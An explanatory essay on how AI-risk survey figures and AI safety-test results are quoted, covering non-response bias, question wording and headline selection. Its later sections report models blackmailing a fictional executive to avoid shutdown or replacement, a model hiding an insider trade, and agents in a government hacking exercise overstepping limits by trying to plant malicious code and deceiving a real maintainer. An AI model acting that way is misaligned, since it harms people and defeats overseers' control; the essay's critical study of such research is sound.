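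This claim is based on actual survey answers from AI researchers. But most of those contacted did not reply, those who did were asked differently worded questions, and the speakers who made the number famous picked the highest result.

### The 162 people behind the 2022 figure

In the summer of 2022 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, emailed about 4,271 researchers who had published at one of two leading machine learning conferences. It received 738 responses, some partial, for a response rate of 17%. The group's *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives the wording of three questions about the worst outcomes. The broadest asked participants to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to estimate how likely it was that the long-run effect on humanity would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The median answer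 was 5%.

AI Impacts also asked some participants one of two more explicit questions. One group estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median was also 5%. The other group estimated the probability that human inability to control future AI systems would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%.

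The famous claim about AI researchers and extinction comes from a median answer of 10%, which means that at least half the group answered 10% or more. In March 2023 the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin said in their talk *The AI Dilemma* that half of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance that humans go extinct from our inability to control AI. The mention of control shows which survey question they used. Later that month they and the historian Yuval Noah Harari repeated the figure in the *New York Times* and described the survey as covering more than 700 people. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out the same year that only 162 people had answered that question.

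Harris and Raskin had also picked a result that is hard to reconcile with the other one. Losing control of AI is one way AI could destroy humanity, so it can't be more probable than AI destroying humanity by any means. AI Impacts notes this inconsistency and suggests it may come from noise, since different people answered the two questions, or from the common tendency to find a specific story more believable than a general one.

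Mitchell's count is right, but the line has a worse problem than the small number. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the 162 are a fair sample of everyone who took part, with a margin of error of about eight points. On the broad question, which 559 people answered, 48% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, while another 25% put the chance at zero. So "about half" also holds in a group more than three times as large, although an extremely bad outcome doesn't have to mean human extinction.

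People who quit partway are a bigger concern, since only 536 of the 738 participants finished the survey. If the other 202 would all have answered below 10%, the share answering 10% or higher would fall from about half to 36%. More than 3,500 other researchers did not respond at all. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* summarizes the answers to the explicit questions as "P(doom)=5-10%", which at least includes both medians.

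### The same questions in 2023 and 2024

In October 2023 AI Impacts repeated the survey on a larger scale, contacting about 20,000 authors from six publication venues. Of these, 2,778 (15%) answered. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results for both years. For the 2023 survey, they added a version of the general extinction question with a 100-year time limit.

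| Question | Answers in 2022 | Median in 2022 | Answers in 2023 | Median in 2023 | Gave 10% or more in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run effect "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 559 | 5% | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 149 | 5% | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 162 | 10% | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI causes it within 100 years | Not asked | – | 655 | 5% | 41% |

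The share of worried researchers is 13 points higher on the control question than on the broad one, and the median is twice as high. Speakers can therefore quote whichever question gives them the larger or smaller number they want.

The answers to the two questions differed less than the doubled median suggests, because people answer in round numbers and hardly anyone says 7%. The share of participants who answered 10% or more was 47% on the general question, which put the median at 5%, and 51% on the control question, which put it at 10%. A four-point gap between groups of this size could be chance, but the control question also drew higher answers in 2022, so chance is a less plausible explanation than it was then.

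The same thing happened between 2023 and the next survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the organisers invited 19,874 researchers and got 2,052 answers (10%), of which 1,580 were left after they removed people invited by mistake. The median on the general question doubled from 5% to 10%, which overstates how much more worried researchers had become. Pooled across the three explicit questions, the share of answers of 10% or more rose only from about 47% to 51%.

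The average answer to the three questions was 18.2%, well above the median, because a minority gave very high numbers. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the participants put the chance at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. That describes these answers more fairly than any single percentage does, and quoting only the median hides the disagreement.

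The publication date can also mislead. The results appeared the month Coxon resigned, but participants had answered 21 months earlier, long before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Portfolio.hu reasonably concludes that the worry is older than the recent wave of warnings and extends beyond a few loud insiders. The sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds participants. The survey therefore can't show whether Hubinger's colleagues agree with him.

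The survey also gives little support for treating the 10% figure as a demand for a slowdown. When asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% of respondents chose faster than now, 29% the current speed and 34% slower. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Opinion may well have shifted during 2026, but the surveys also asked different things, one about the pace that would make researchers most optimistic and the other about a policy they would back, and they may have reached quite different researchers.

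Journalists' mistakes with these numbers sometimes understate researchers' concern. IFLScience described the 5% from 2023 as the "mean" prediction, but the mean on the broad question was 9%. It also quoted Grace and colleagues as saying that between 41% and 51% of participants gave a "greater than 10 percent" chance. That error is in the paper itself, although the paper's summary correctly says "at least". If 51% had given more than 10% on the control question, the median would also have been above 10%.

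### What the missing 85% could change

Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who answer a survey hold different opinions from those who don't. Because 85% of the invited researchers did not respond in 2023, this error could in principle be very large.

In its simplest form, the result is that 15% answered and half of them put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more. Those worried participants make up 7.5% of everyone on the list. The true share is therefore between 7.5%, if none of those who didn't answer agree with them, and 92.5%, if all of them do. The answers alone can't narrow this range. For the 2024 survey, in which 10% answered and 51% of them put the chance at 10% or more, the range is about 5% to 95%.

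To get any further, we have to ask how differently the two camps would need to behave. The relation has the same form as Bayes' rule, with a reply to the email as the evidence:

odds among participants = odds among all researchers × (response rate of the worried / response rate of the rest)

If only 20% of all researchers put the risk at 5% or more, a list of 100 would include 20 worried researchers. Each group would have to supply 7.5 of the 15 replies, so 37.5% of the worried researchers and 9.4% of the other 80 would have to reply, a ratio of four to one.

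| True share at 5% or more | Response rate of the worried | Response rate of the rest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75% | 8.3% | 9 |
| 20% | 37.5% | 9.4% | 4 |
| 30% | 25% | 10.7% | 2.3 |
| 40% | 18.8% | 12.5% | 1.5 |
| 60% | 12.5% | 18.8% | 0.67 |

These figures slightly favour the sceptic because they assume that half of participants gave 5% or more. On the broad question, 58% did. If the true share were 20%, researchers who would give 5% or more would have to be 5.5 times as likely to respond as the others to produce that result.

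AI Impacts looked up details of many people who had not replied, so we can compare the ratios in the table with measured ones. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, reports the results in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Women took part at about 66% of the overall rate, so men were about 1.6 times as likely to answer. Women also expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, so their underrepresentation distorts the result. But they made up only about a tenth of the people on the list. Even if the share of worried people differed by 30 points between men and women, the missing women would move the total by about one point. Researchers whose first degree was from Asia answered at 84% of the overall rate and gave higher probabilities of catastrophe, so their underrepresentation slightly lowered the survey's estimate of the risk.

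The largest of these gaps is far short of four to one. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because what researchers who didn't respond think about extinction can't be looked up the way their gender and education can. A person's opinion about AI may also affect their willingness to answer a questionnaire about it much more than their gender does.

Some of Grace's other evidence bears on whether people's opinions about AI affected who responded. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 15% of the people who opened the survey and looked at the questions left without answering any. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered anything, 95% reached the end. If the extinction questions had put off many sceptics, more people should have quit when they reached them. Some people will have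 recognised AI Impacts or followed the links to its earlier surveys, but probably not thousands.

We can also roughly estimate how much the people most likely to skew the results could matter. In 2023, 10.3% of participants said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. If all of them were in the half who put the risk at 5% or more, and no non-respondents shared their interest, removing them would lower that share from 50% to 44%. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll which suggested that perhaps 10% of non-respondents stay away because of their opinions. If all of those people put the risk below 5%, the true share would be 46% rather than 50%. Both corrections together bring it to roughly 40%.

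For the most useful check, Grace looked only at participants who had thought "a little" or "very little" about smarter-than-human machines, meaning the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole group. These researchers are unlikely to have spent fifteen minutes on the survey because they were worried about the danger.

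So a ratio of 1.5 to 1 is easy to believe, but 4 to 1 is not. If all the researchers had answered, the share who put the risk at 5% or more could plausibly be 40%, but is unlikely to be 10%. These estimates apply to the 2023 survey. The 2022 survey, the source of the famous line, had a much lower completion rate, and fewer people replied in 2024.

Grace also describes a better test, which AI Impacts has not run. AI Impacts paid participants $50 and could offer some people much more. If those who responded only because of the extra money were as worried as the rest, non-response bias would be a minor problem. If they were much less worried, AI Impacts could estimate the size of the bias from the difference.

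### How much thought goes into an answer of 5%

The result for people who had hardly thought about the subject answers one objection to the survey but raises another. If their median is the same as everyone else's, the 5% figure doesn't seem to draw on much expertise. It may be what an educated person says when a stranger asks for the probability of something frightening that she can't rule out.

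Grace and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates to estimate the extinction risk from AI. Some participants first saw examples of unlikely events, such as the one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were lower than the others' by a factor of almost a million.

Grace doubts that this explains her results. Someone who estimates the chance at one in a million but feels she must enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why she would enter 5. Participants who had thought a lot about the subject, and so had presumably seen other small probabilities, gave numbers similar to or somewhat higher than those of other participants. Grace also knows of only one case in which the effect has been found.

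Her reply deals well with people who round up a tiny number, but less well with people who had no number in mind until they were asked. An obvious experiment is to give half of the next survey's participants the lightning example. AI researchers are more used to probabilities than college graduates in general, so their answers might not change. Until somebody tries it, we know much more about who answered the question than about how firmly they believe their answers.

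### Why only 3% named extinction as their greatest worry

Critics of the AI Impacts surveys have their own figure, from a survey by a team at University College London. In the summer of 2024, the team emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers and asked them, among other things, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) sorted the 3,718 written answers into topics in *What are AI researchers worried about?* and found that only 3.4% were about existential risk. They present this as a corrective to the prominence of such risks in the media and in policy, and conclude that most researchers see AI as a fairly normal technology.

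They also object to AI Impacts asking for probabilities, arguing that this treats researchers as though they had special access to the future and hides how uncertain and divided the field is. They add that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

The two teams also disagree about whose survey had the better response. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts all 7,595 people who started the questionnaire. Only 5,318 people, or 5.3% of those invited, completed it, and the final analysis covers 4,260, or 4.3%. Counting everyone who started is a recognised method, and 7.6% is the right figure to compare with AI Impacts' 15%, which also includes people who entered any answer. The completion rates were 5.3% and about 14%. Grace instead compares her 15% with 4% for the London survey, which sets the broadest count for her survey against the narrowest for the other. Her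 survey did better on either measure, but by a factor of two or three rather than four.

Only 3.7% of the people invited to take the London survey wrote an answer to the question about their greatest worry. If we assume nothing about the rest, the true share of researchers who worry most about existential risk lies between 0.1% and 96%, an even wider range than for the American figure. The team offered no payment, did not report a comparison with those who didn't respond, and accepts that people who respond to such a survey are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

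If both surveys reached a fair sample, however, both numbers can still be right. Someone might think it 95% likely that AI will fill election campaigns with fake videos and 10% likely that it will one day end human control over the world. If asked for her one biggest worry, she may well name the videos, because she expects to see them next year. She would then be among the 51% in the AI Impacts survey and the 97% in the London survey.

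Percentages were also small for every topic because respondents were asked for a single worry. Malicious use was the most common answer at only 10.6%, followed further down by bias at 4.5%, privacy at 4.0% and environmental harm at 1.3%. The figure for bias doesn't show that the other 95% of researchers think it is unimportant. Existential risk ranked sixteenth among about 50 topics, between opaque systems and overuse.

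The 3.4% also depends on how the topics are divided. O'Donovan and colleagues had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these would bring the total to 12% at most, and the right figure is lower because one answer could count under several topics. Some of the alignment answers are also about everyday decisions. One example in the paper is a worry about using AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing that it is aligned with our interests.

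The best evidence that the two results are compatible comes from AI Impacts, which asked the same pool of participants about both probabilities and concerns. In 2024, the spread of false information ranked first among the scenarios listed, with 83% of those who rated them saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figures for the two scenarios about powerful AI with the wrong goals were 46% and 43%. In the same survey, the median probability given for extinction or something like it was 10%.

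*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 272 international experts, who considered 24 kinds of risk. They picked the three that worried them most over the next five years, and only 26.8% chose the most popular answer, weapons and cyberattacks. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth in severity. The comparison is imperfect because experts rated severity only in their own fields, but it suggests that what people worry about is a poor guide to what they think would be worst.

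Still, the combination is troubling if we take the 10% literally. A one-in-ten chance that everybody dies would be worse than almost any amount of fake video, and we might expect someone who fully believed in it to mention it. Perhaps researchers, like most people, keep remote disasters apart from their daily worries. Perhaps the 10% is a loosely held estimate that a lightning example could shift. Many may also be thinking of something other than extinction, since the question includes "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and Grace says that some participants described such outcomes in their comments. The London survey can't distinguish between these explanations, but it does make it less likely that researchers hold the 10% confidently and feel it deeply.

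Researchers' main worries also differed by whether they thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable. About 5% of those who did named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. The latter group was far more likely to worry about hype.

### Asking people who are already worried

AI Impacts and the London team tried to reach researchers in general. Other polls sample groups that were self-selected or chosen for their interest in the subject, and the figures from these polls vary much more widely.

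| Who answered | When | Number of people | Probability | Of what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, who have a strong record in forecasting contests | 2022 | 88 | 0.38% | Extinction through AI by 2100 |
| AI experts in the same study | 2022 | Part of a group of 59 with nuclear and biology experts | 3% | The same |
| General experts on existential risk in the same study | 2022 | 15 | 4.75% | The same |
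| Authors at AI conferences | 2024 | About 1,500 | 10% | Extinction or similar disempowerment |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | 59 | 25% | AI catastrophe |
| Audience at a book event at Harvard | Before and after the event | 89 | 50%, then 70% | AI catastrophe |

The 2022 figures come from work by Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues cite. The questions differ, so the exact size of the gaps between rows means little, but the direction is what one would expect. AI safety work and Anthropic both attract people who were already worried, and people usually attend a book event because of the book. Selection doesn't explain the rise from 50% to 70%, unless the unconvinced skipped the second poll, because the same people were in the room and had only heard more argument.

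A milder version of the pattern appears within the AI Impacts survey, where participants who had thought more about the risks gave higher probabilities. Careful thought may make people more worried, or worried people may think about the subject more. Participants answered only once, so the survey can't separate the two explanations. It would help to follow the same researchers for several years to see whether those who began indifferent became more worried as they read more.

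Superforecasters are also a selected group, but they were selected for their accuracy on other questions, which is a better reason to listen to them than attendance at a talk. However, their record covers events over months or a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting extinction.

Single estimates are the extreme case, because reporters choose them one at a time. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade, about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and a reported 70% from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Irving's estimate has no time limit, while Williams's covers the next three years and assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown. A quarter of the participants in the 2024 survey put the risk at 1% or less, and a reporter looking for striking estimates will not mention any of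 them.

### Other questions that produce a 10%

Several newer polls ask about catastrophes much smaller than extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public, then scores their predictions. In a poll in the late spring of 2026, it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Bloomberg called the institute's polling the best attempt it knew of to forecast such things, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of the article, *Bloomberg: Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*.

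That outcome overlaps only partly with the one in the AI Impacts questions. If somebody used AI to design a virus that killed 900 million people, the event would count under the institute's question, but humanity would recover, so it would not count as extinction or anything similarly permanent. If AI systems took permanent control of the world without killing anyone, that would count under the AI Impacts questions but not the institute's. An answer to one therefore can't confirm or refute an answer to the other. The 10% in the institute's question is the share of the population that dies, but a hurried reader could easily mistake it for a probability.

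NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* quotes another 10% figure, from more than 270 experts in a report by the MIT AI Risk Initiative. This is the probability, without further safeguards, of an event within five years that causes more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. A cyberattack could meet that definition through financial losses alone, without killing anyone. NDTV states the definition correctly and presents the figure as one of the less alarming estimates. But the figure appears under that headline, a few lines after Hinton's 10% for the death of all humans, and many readers will remember only that the experts agree on 10%.

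*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the general AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10.0%, and nine out of ten answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human experts. The 1,321 researchers who answered the identical question in 2023 had a median of 5%. The paper does not treat the models' answers as independent judgments, and says they probably reflect the text the models learned from, including published expert polls, and their developers' training choices. A reader who asks a chatbot to check the famous 10% figure may therefore get the same figure and mistake it for confirmation, and asking ten more chatbots would add almost no evidence.

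## Headlines about AI models misbehaving in safety tests

Safety tests seem to offer firmer evidence than survey answers, which are opinions about the future, because they record something a model has already done. The most famous result of this kind dates from May 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 and published a system card, a long technical report on the model's abilities and faults. One of the stories that followed was the BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*. The headline is true, but it reached readers only after researchers, the company's writers, and news editors had each chosen what to include.

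### How Anthropic built the blackmail test

Anthropic's testers had Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to company emails implying that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the change was having an affair. They also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The system card, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, reports that Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and as having the same values. It did so more often when the emails implied that the values differed.

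*Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?* quotes Anthropic's explanation that Opus 4's only options were blackmail or accepting its replacement. When given more freedom, the model strongly preferred milder methods such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, a detail that also appeared on Slashdot.

A larger study, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, followed in June 2025 and tested 16 models from several developers. The title is the researchers' term for a model choosing harmful actions on its own to pursue a goal. In the main version, each model handled email for a fictional firm and was told to serve American interests. The firm then dropped that aim, and an executive who was having an affair planned to shut the model down the same day. The researchers wrote the emails to make blackmail look like the only way to prevent the shutdown. Colleagues had already failed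 to change the executive's mind, the rest of the board was out of reach, and his likely successors agreed with him.

Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96 of 100 runs, but the results for Opus 4 varied greatly with the set-up.

| What Opus 4 faced | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Threat of replacement, and a goal that conflicted with the firm's | 96% |
| The same, plus an instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage | 37% |
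| Threat of replacement only | 86% |
| Threat of replacement, when asked to judge whether this was a test and it answered "real" | 55% |
| The same, when it answered "test" | 6.5% |
| No threat and no conflict | 0% |

None of the 16 models blackmailed anyone in the version without a threat or a conflict.

### Who chose what readers saw

Anthropic's researchers set out to find a failure, and they openly describe repeatedly revising the prompts to make two models, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Opus 4, more likely to do harm. They did not tune the prompts to other companies' models and had not necessarily expected such high rates from them, which is evidence against the result being a quirk of prompts fitted to one system. But because the prompts weren't tuned to those other models, a low rate for one of them isn't very reassuring. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never blackmailed anyone with the standard prompt,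 but did in 12% of runs after the researchers made a small addition.

The study's write-up presents the most striking numbers first. The opening chart shows five models with misbehavior rates between 79% and 96%, averaging 86%. The average for all 16 models was 62%, and four of them were at 15% or less. Meta and Alibaba, the developers whose models had the lowest rates, appear only in the full chart further down. Still, nine of the 16 models reached at least 79%, so the opening chart isn't grossly misleading.

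In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's announcement of the study, which opened with models from several companies trying to blackmail a fictional user "despite only harmless business instructions". Those instructions, though harmless, strongly affected the results. When the researchers removed the instruction to serve American interests, which also removed the goal conflict, the average blackmail rate fell from 62% to 33%. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell from 80% to about zero.

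Editors then made their own selection from the 120-page system card. The card also described copies of Opus 4 drifting into expressions of gratitude and "spiritual bliss" when left to talk to each other. PC Gamer reported this, but under a headline about blackmail "in 84 percent of rollouts" that didn't explain what the rollouts were. Fox Business' *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it* said in its first sentence that the model "isn't afraid to use" its ability to blackmail developers. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) also reported that Anthropic had given Opus 4 a higher risk rating than any of its earlier models. The article explained that the rating was largely about weapons, but a reader who skimmed it could easily assume that the blackmail was the reason.

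The articles were mostly more careful than their headlines. Fortune (2025) called the scenario fictional near the top of its article, PC Gamer warned that the 84% figure needed context, and Fox Business said the affair was made up. Headline writers kept the blackmail, the threat of removal and sometimes the percentage, but left out the fictional setting, the lack of alternatives and the model's preference for pleading. People who saw only the headline are therefore the most likely to be misled.

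Some critics think this coverage suited Anthropic. *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?* cites a report by Andrew Deck of the Nieman Journalism Lab on critics who see the company's safety disclosures as spin, meant to make its model look powerful and the company look responsible. Goldman (2025), a journalist at Fortune, argued that hiding test results won't keep the public safe, and neither will turning every problem into "a salacious headline". When the press amplifies alarming results, it can also lead laboratories to withhold them, because a company that publishes a test and gets a week of blackmail stories has a reason to publish less next time.

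### Why a search for failures cannot give a rate

Car makers run crash tests to find out how a car can fail, and the tests are useful even though they don't measure how often cars crash. Anthropic's researchers had the same purpose. If a model is capable of blackmail, it is much better to find out in a test with a fictional executive than after it blackmails a real one, and waiting for blackmail to appear in a random sample of office work could take years.

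The same method makes the result a poor estimate of frequency. Suppose that a share *q* of all the situations a model might meet would lead it to blackmail someone, and that researchers try *n* of these situations at random. The chance that they find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If *q* is the share of situations that would cause blackmail, researchers who try 300 situations are practically certain to find a failure when *q* is 10%, and have a 95% chance when *q* is 1%. Finding one therefore favours the more dangerous model by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.05, even though its *q* is ten times higher. It is stronger evidence against a very safe model. If only one situation in 10,000 would cause blackmail, the chance of finding one falls to 3%, so finding one favours a *q* of 1% over a *q* of 0.01% by a ratio of about 32. Even that ratio is too high for a search like Anthropic's,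 because researchers who revise their prompts towards failure will find it sooner than this formula predicts.

The 96% itself is quite precise. With 100 runs, the true rate in that scenario probably lies between 90% and 98%. But a reader who wonders whether her own assistant might blackmail her needs a different quantity, which is the sum over all situations of

how often the situation arises × how often the model blackmails someone in it

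The test measured how often the model attempted blackmail in one extreme situation. If something like that situation came up once in ten million uses, the 96% figure would overstate the overall rate of blackmail attempts by a factor of ten million. But if people used the model a billion times a year, about 96 people would still receive a blackmail threat each year.

Anthropic's researchers wrote that they knew of no such case in real use and that nothing in their work suggested models are inclined to blackmail people spontaneously. They also noted that their prompts put all the important facts close together, which may have made the models more likely to use every one of them.

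The test may also have understated the danger. When the researchers asked Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive far more often in the runs where it stated that the situation was real. A more realistic scenario might therefore have produced more blackmail, though the researchers doubt that the model's stated conclusions can be trusted.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), states these limits more explicitly. They warn that they deliberately searched for interesting failures and tailored details of many scenarios to the models they were working with. They open each case with the clearest transcript they found, then give a rough frequency from 20 runs per model. They consider 20 runs enough to show that a behaviour recurs, but too few to rank the models. A model that behaves well in all 20 runs could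 still misbehave about 14% of the time.

### What a negative word adds to a headline

The best evidence on why editors prefer the darker version comes from Upworthy, a website that became hugely popular in the 2010s by testing its headlines on readers. Its editors often had to write 25 headlines per story. The site then showed the most promising ones to different visitors at random and counted the clicks. Since each test compared headlines for a single story, differences in clicks must have come largely from the wording.

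Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, started with 22,743 of these tests from 2013 to 2015 and kept the 12,448 that compared different headlines. Visitors had seen the 53,699 headlines in those tests more than 205 million times. The researchers registered their hypotheses and methods before receiving the data. In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The most common negative words were "wrong", "bad" and "awful".

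These changes are relative to an average click rate of only 1.39%, so one more negative word would raise the rate to about 1.42%, or 320 extra clicks for every million times the headline appears. A single reader would never notice the difference, but an editor who always keeps the winning version would drift towards negative wording over thousands of stories, even without wanting to frighten anybody. The effect appeared at Upworthy even though it marketed itself as a source of positive news.

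Words associated with fear slightly reduced clicks, contrary to what Robertson and colleagues had predicted, while words associated with sadness increased them. They note that clicking is private, unlike sharing, and that earlier work had linked fear and anger to sharing. A frightening AI headline may therefore gain more from reposts than from clicks. Longer headlines also got more clicks, so adding "in a fictional test" to a headline on a site like Upworthy would not necessarily have reduced readership.

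*Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* (Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) later found that negative wording and references to social groups each add to a headline's appeal. It used the same Upworthy archive, so it is not independent confirmation. None of the tests was about AI, all are more than ten years old, and they measured how readers responded to headlines rather than which headlines newspaper editors chose. They also compared headlines for the same story, so they can't measure the effect of choosing to write about blackmail instead of the other contents of a 120-page document, which probably mattered more than any single word.

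### The comparison with talking apes

In July 2025, twelve researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, criticised much of the research behind these stories. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), compares studies of "scheming" (covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend) to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

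Ape language researchers reported striking anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. But nobody had counted how often apes produced such combinations by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs and that much of Nim's signing consisted of requests for food. Funding for the field collapsed after he published his findings.

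Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on scheming. One example is the widely repeated story that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and deceived him by pretending to be blind. Those who retell it rarely mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser for the model. Summerfield and colleagues also criticise the lack of control conditions, meaning comparison tests without the feature that supposedly causes the behaviour. A model that wavers between two contradictory instructions, one of which is to shut down, can seem to be fighting for survival. They suggest also giving a model equally contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend. If it wavers there too, the contradiction alone could explain its behaviour in the shutdown test.

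They also object to language that implies beliefs and desires, such as Anthropic's description of models as "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions". They compare a model to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster tells the audience little about how he behaves at home. They note that most of the papers came from a small, close-knit group who already expected very powerful AI to arrive soon.

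They criticize the blackmail study because its scenario pushed the models hard and closed off other routes, so it is little evidence of how often models would do this elsewhere. This is right, although the study did have a control condition, in which no model blackmailed anyone. That control shows that the threat and the conflict caused the blackmail, but not what a model would do under the same threat with a decent way out. Anthropic's researchers say that models preferred ethical methods when they had them, but they give no rate for this in the study's main text, and that rate would be the most useful figure to compare with the 96%.

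A common reply is that a single case can be enough. If someone claims that safety training reliably stops models from blackmailing people, one repeatable counterexample refutes the claim, however artificial the test. Summerfield and colleagues quote an earlier paper in which a model hid an insider trade from its manager. The paper describes its example as an "existence proof" and draws no conclusions about frequency. On the day the June study came out, a post on the forum LessWrong defended it under the title *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*.

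Summerfield and colleagues argue that a single event may be an accident. A tennis player who wrongly calls a serve out may be cheating or may have made a mistake, and only repetition can show which. The TaskRabbit story lacks that repetition, but the blackmail result recurred in 96 of 100 runs, appeared in models from several companies, and came with published code. It is good evidence that the model can behave this way, but journalists presented it as a description of how the model normally behaves.

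Summerfield and colleagues disagree with researchers who would lower the standard of evidence because scheming could be catastrophic. They argue that letting the stakes influence how one reads the data invites groupthink and could discredit the whole field. But they accept that models change quickly and that an early, rough report is sometimes justified, and they do not claim that scheming is impossible, or even unlikely in future models.

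### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

A year later, their own institute had an alarming result to publish. In late July 2026, AISI was testing whether AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) could solve a difficult hacking exercise on a simulated network. Some went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting harm.

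AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two from one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The report also gives the number of runs for each of these models, so readers can calculate the rates.

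| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

A writer could truthfully report that one model went out of bounds in a fifth of its runs, or that 92% of all runs had no incident. The table lets a reader check either claim and see how little evidence there is about the other five models, which had about nine runs each.

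AISI also reports that its staff had deliberately switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and given the agents open internet access, but had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise by the intended route. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

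The 21% is also less reliable than it looks. Some agents left accounts and materials that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. The denominator of 122 covers only one evaluation, which became the subject of a public report because something had gone wrong in it. Estimating how often AISI's tests go wrong would require knowing how many similar evaluations had no such problem. AISI has begun to check past evaluations for behaviour it may have missed, which could eventually supply that number.

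AISI's careful report still drew alarming headlines. Scientific American titled its article *AI agents went rogue again*, and the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) titled his *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, began his comments with "It happened again." But AISI had made the denominator, 122 runs, easy to copy, and all three gave it in the text. Scientific American also explained that AISI had switched off the filters.

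### Do the incidents of 2026 prove the earlier tests right?

By the autumn of 2026, people who had taken the blackmail test seriously could point to AISI's report, the attack on Hugging Face and other breaches during AI companies' own tests. In AISI's test, an agent tried to deceive real people without being told to. The attempts failed, but AISI says this kind of deception was largely theoretical until recently. Sceptics can no longer reasonably say, as they could in 2025, that models try to deceive people only in stories that researchers have written for them.

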